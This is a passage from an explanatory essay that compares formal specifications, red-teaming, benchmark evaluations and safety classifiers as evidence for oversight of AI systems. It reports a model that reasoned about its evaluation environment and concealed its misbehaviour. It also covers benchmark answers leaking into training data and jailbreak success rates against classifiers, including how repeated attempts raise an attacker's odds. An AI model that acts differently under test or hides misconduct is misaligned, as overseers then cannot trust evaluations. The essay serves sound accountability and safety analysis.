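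METR had set its standard rule beforehand, so it had a principled reason to prefer 11.3 hours. But the rule depends on a definition of cheating, and METR's includes "strategies disallowed by the task", so what counts as cheating depends on how carefully someone worded each task. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. Readers can dispute those grounds because METR stated them.

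Even a very good result may be ambiguous. METR found that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment, so it may behave differently in a test than in use. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that people had noticed these behaviours. It might worry more if a later model showed far fewer of them, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

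The evaluation has another weakness as a record for a forum, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that this review by OpenAI did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Many evaluations are less independent. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

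A computer can score answers without a person judging each one, but the scoring rule must still be correct. For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI models repair software. Each of its 500 problems gives the model a description of a fault, and a repair succeeds if it passes every test in a set the model does not see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced software engineers. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

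In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One problem asks for a program to use more information when it draws diagrams, but its tests require a function called get_annotation, which is not in the description. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not request. For example, one description includes a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. The remaining seven had other defects. In the terms of the sorting example, most of these tests were too strong as specifications.

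OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so tests that reject correct repairs are probably less common among the other 362. This choice also made it hard to find tests that accept wrong repairs, because such tests make a problem look easy and OpenAI left the easy problems out. Ma and colleagues audited repairs that had passed their tests and found that nearly a third were wrong on some input.

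Three experts reviewed each problem in 2024 before it entered the collection, but the faults remained. Many models' training data also included the answers, because the problems come from public software. Some models could reproduce the original repair word for word when given a hint, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. A high score could therefore reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but according to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, it later found serious faults in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

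Formal specifications are not inherently more trustworthy than tests. The audit of CLEVER found faults in half of its formal specifications, even though people had reviewed them. Both need validation, and a developer who publishes only a score omits the scoring rule, which most needs checking.

Safety evaluations also involve value judgements. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Building such an index requires deciding which requests are harmful and how to weigh answering a harmful request against refusing a harmless one. Suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while another scores 90 and 95. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, by 92.5 to 89.5. If refusing harmful requests counts three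 times as much, the first scores higher, by about 94 to 91. A hospital and a school might reasonably want different weights, so a forum should ask any developer who cites a model's rank on the index which weights produced it.

### Safety filters

A filter acts while the system is in use, so it can prevent harm as well as measure it. The best-documented example began as research described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid. It permits chemistry homework, for instance, but not help with chemical weapons. Claude then generated many example conversations of each kind, and Anthropic used them to train two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies.

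Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filter reduced the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The share of harmless requests that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The newer version, from January 2026, works in two stages. A probe that needs very little computation reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests at 0.05 per cent, measured over a month of real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that in more than 1,700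 hours of red-teaming nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. Testers have still found weaknesses in both generations of these classifiers and in every system that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find them between two models released six months apart.

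The 4.4 per cent is the success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rate was also measured only on the prompts in the test, and new prompts may succeed more or less often.

The 0.05 per cent refusal rate is an average over all harmless requests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 comes from someone with a legitimate question about toxic chemicals. A filter could refuse half of those people and nobody else, and its overall rate would still be 0.05 per cent. *The Entanglement Wall*, a study from July 2026, found a similar problem in filters that read a model's internal activity. It tested them on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. At thresholds carried over from other data, the main filters blocked most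 of the harmless requests. The study did not test Anthropic's system, but its results show why a toxicologist should ask Anthropic for the refusal rate on harmless questions about toxic chemicals.

Somebody also has to choose how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied this threshold for one filter. The model answered very few harmful requests from one collection at almost any threshold, but it answered many more from another collection as the threshold became more permissive. A company that published results only for the first collection would make its choice of threshold look unimportant.

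Safety filters can also have mathematical guarantees. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 hazards, and a filter gives each a danger score. They set the blocking threshold at the lowest of the 99 scores, so a new hazard gets through only if it scores lower than all of them. If the new hazard is "exchangeable" with the old ones, meaning that each of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one, the chance that it gets through is at most 1 in 100. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) applies guarantees of this general kind to filters that judge a machine's actions from camera images. It states that, for the guarantees to hold, engineers must fix the scoring method before they set the threshold, and the recorded hazards must be exchangeable with those the machine will meet. Under these conditions, every scoring method has the same limit on missed hazards,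 but the methods differ in how many safe actions they block.

Such a guarantee resembles a formal specification because its assumptions are explicit and a critic can challenge them. The exchangeability assumption fails when an attacker invents a new kind of request or an owner moves a robot to a different factory.

After a failure, a filter's log can show that a request scored 0.74, below the blocking threshold of 0.80, so the filter let it through as configured. The log does not explain why the request scored 0.74, because the score comes from a trained network. The forum can still ask who chose the threshold and on what evidence, and it can compare the request with the written constitution. If the constitution forbids such requests, the filter failed to apply the company's own rule.

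### The case for relying on tests and filters

Formal specifications cover only the hazards their writers thought of, and better proofs cannot change that. The design of Uber's self-driving car in Tempe did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. A verifier would have had no requirement for this case to check, whereas a red team could have found the problem in an afternoon by testing the car with a bicycle on an empty road.

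Evaluations can also test behaviour that nobody can specify formally. No rule about text separates safe from unsafe answers about paracetamol, but a health service can have doctors read 500 of a chatbot's answers and count the dangerous ones. Filters, meanwhile, protect models that are far too large to verify. Nobody can yet prove that one of these models never helps to make a weapon, but in less than a year Anthropic cut the extra computation its classifiers need from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent. A critic can fairly ask why a company should spend its limited safety budget on specifications.

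Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from October 2024. He isn't hostile to formal methods, and he maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library used by about a million programmers. A programmer states a property, such as "the output contains each value as often as the input does", and the library generates inputs to try to violate it. If 100 independently drawn random inputs pass, the property could still fail on up to about 3 per cent of such inputs, by the 3/n rule. But the test takes seconds, works on ordinary programs, and doesn't need a full specification.

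Besides citing the size of modern networks, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof relative to an environment model only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that the model matches the world. His example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and he estimates that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing what worries them and why they think it would or would not happen.

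He welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace general AI systems. Explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies that rely on them will lose customers. Restricting AI to verified tools would not last either, because anyone can put a tool in a loop and let it choose its next action. If engineers have proved that a payment tool never sends more than $1,000 at a time, an agent that calls it 100 times can still send $100,000 without violating anything they proved.

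Events since 2024 have weakened only part of this case. The proofs for 123 software libraries show that verified code takes much less work to produce than it did, but they do not affect the argument about large networks. Specifying the daily total instead of the single payment would fix the payment example, but someone has to think of the loop first. Ammann accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones that matter most and take a great deal of labour to build. She presents her approach as part of a portfolio that includes testing, and argues that the work per system would fall because several AI models can share one environment model and one specification. Bloomfield and Rushby, both longtime assurance specialists, still call such proposals speculative and prefer simple guards around the AI.

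Threat modelling still has the problem Hatfield-Dodds identifies, because "we think this would not happen" is also a claim about the world. A company that published a signed threat model in clear prose, with the tests it ran for each threat, would give a forum much of what a formal specification offers, and for systems like chatbots this may be the best record available. But two assessors could disagree about whether the company had kept to the threat model, and no program would detect a missing premise like the inequality in the RSS proof.

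So premise 6 is true only in a narrow sense. Red-team reports, scores and filter logs record what happened, but a forum also needs a statement of what should have happened. That statement need not be formal, though the case for making it formal is strongest where the rule concerns measurable quantities and a dispute about its meaning would have serious consequences.

### The four compared

| | Coverage | Main assumptions | Cost | Evidence left | Who can check it |
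|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal specification, with a proof or monitor | Every case the assumptions allow, but only for the listed properties | The environment model is right, the trusted base works, and the rule says what people meant | High for writing and validating the rule; falling for proofs | The rule, its assumptions, and a certificate or monitor log | Anyone with the text and a checker, though few can read the formula |
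| Red-teaming | Whatever the team thinks of and has time to try | The team is as skilled and persistent as real attackers | Experts' time, again after each major update | Failures that others can repeat; very little if the team finds none | Anyone with the same version can confirm a failure; nobody can confirm that the search was thorough |
| Evaluation | The chosen tasks, and similar ones if the sample is representative | Independent trials, unchanged conditions, a sound scoring rule, and tasks the model has not seen | Low for each run; high for building and auditing the tasks | Scores, and the answers if testers keep them | Anyone with the model and the tasks |
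| Safety filter | Everything that passes through it, with some errors in both directions | Requests in use resemble those in training | About 1% more computing in Anthropic's latest version, plus wrongful refusals | The score, threshold and decision for each request | Usually only the company that runs it |

Evaluations involve a trade-off that the last column doesn't show. If testers publish their tasks, outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train on the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the tasks secret means the public has to trust the testers. A car maker can publish its braking rule without this problem, because the public wants cars that have been trained to satisfy it. Publishing a rule does harm when people can exploit it, as money launderers could with a rule for detecting money laundering.

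### From a red-team finding to a specified property

Each method supplies something another lacks, so engineers can use them in sequence. For a car like Uber's, the work might go as follows.

1. A red team pushes a bicycle across a test track away from any crossing, and the car does not brake.
2. Engineers write the missing requirement, and a named person approves it. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest solid object in the car's path and s(t) is the distance the car needs to stop, the rule is ∀t [ d(t) ≤ s(t) → Brake(t) ].
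3. They prove that the braking program obeys this rule whenever the sensors report the distance correctly.
4. Evaluators test that assumption. If the sensors detect the object in 3,000 independent encounters out of 3,000, the miss rate is at most about 1 in 1,000.
5. A monitor applies the rule on the road and logs each reading and each decision.
6. The red team attacks the new assumptions, for example with a mirror, a trailer or heavy snow.

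Step 2 turns a single incident into a rule for every object and every speed, much as Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications for the 123 libraries. Steps 4 and 6 give the testers better targets, because they can go down the specification's list of assumptions and try to make each one false instead of having to imagine what might go wrong with a whole car.

Engineers still need statistics alongside the proof. If a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and its sensors fail to detect one in 1,000, it will miss someone about every 100 hours, even if its braking program is perfect. The proof shows that the braking program is correct, but the engineers must show separately that the sensors are good enough.

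A layered design can make that task more manageable. To show that a system misses at most one person in a million, testers need 3 million trials without a miss. If the car has two detection systems that fail independently, 3,000 such trials on each can show that each misses at most one person in 1,000, and the two limits multiply to one in a million. That takes only 6,000 trials, with about 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold. The saving depends entirely on independence, so a red team should focus on testing that assumption.

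Language models need a different approach because developers often cannot fix the weaknesses that red teams find. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, while programmers can usually remove an ordinary software fault with a small code change. They recommend treating these weaknesses as permanent and designing the rest of the system around them.

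Suppose a red team persuades the council's chatbot to promise grants to people who do not qualify. More training may make this rarer without ending it. The council can still require that no payment p leaves its accounts without a caseworker's approval:

∀p [ Paid(p) → ApprovedByCaseworker(p) ]

This rule applies to the payment software, which is ordinary code that engineers can verify, so the council can guarantee that the rule holds whatever the chatbot writes. If money goes to the wrong person, the record will show either which caseworker approved the payment or that the proof's assumptions failed.

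The rule does not help a woman who turned down a job because the chatbot had promised her a grant. The only records the council has that bear on her complaint are its written policy, its evaluation scores, the filter's log and the red team's report. If the report described such false promises and the council launched the chatbot anyway, the report may be the most important document in her case.
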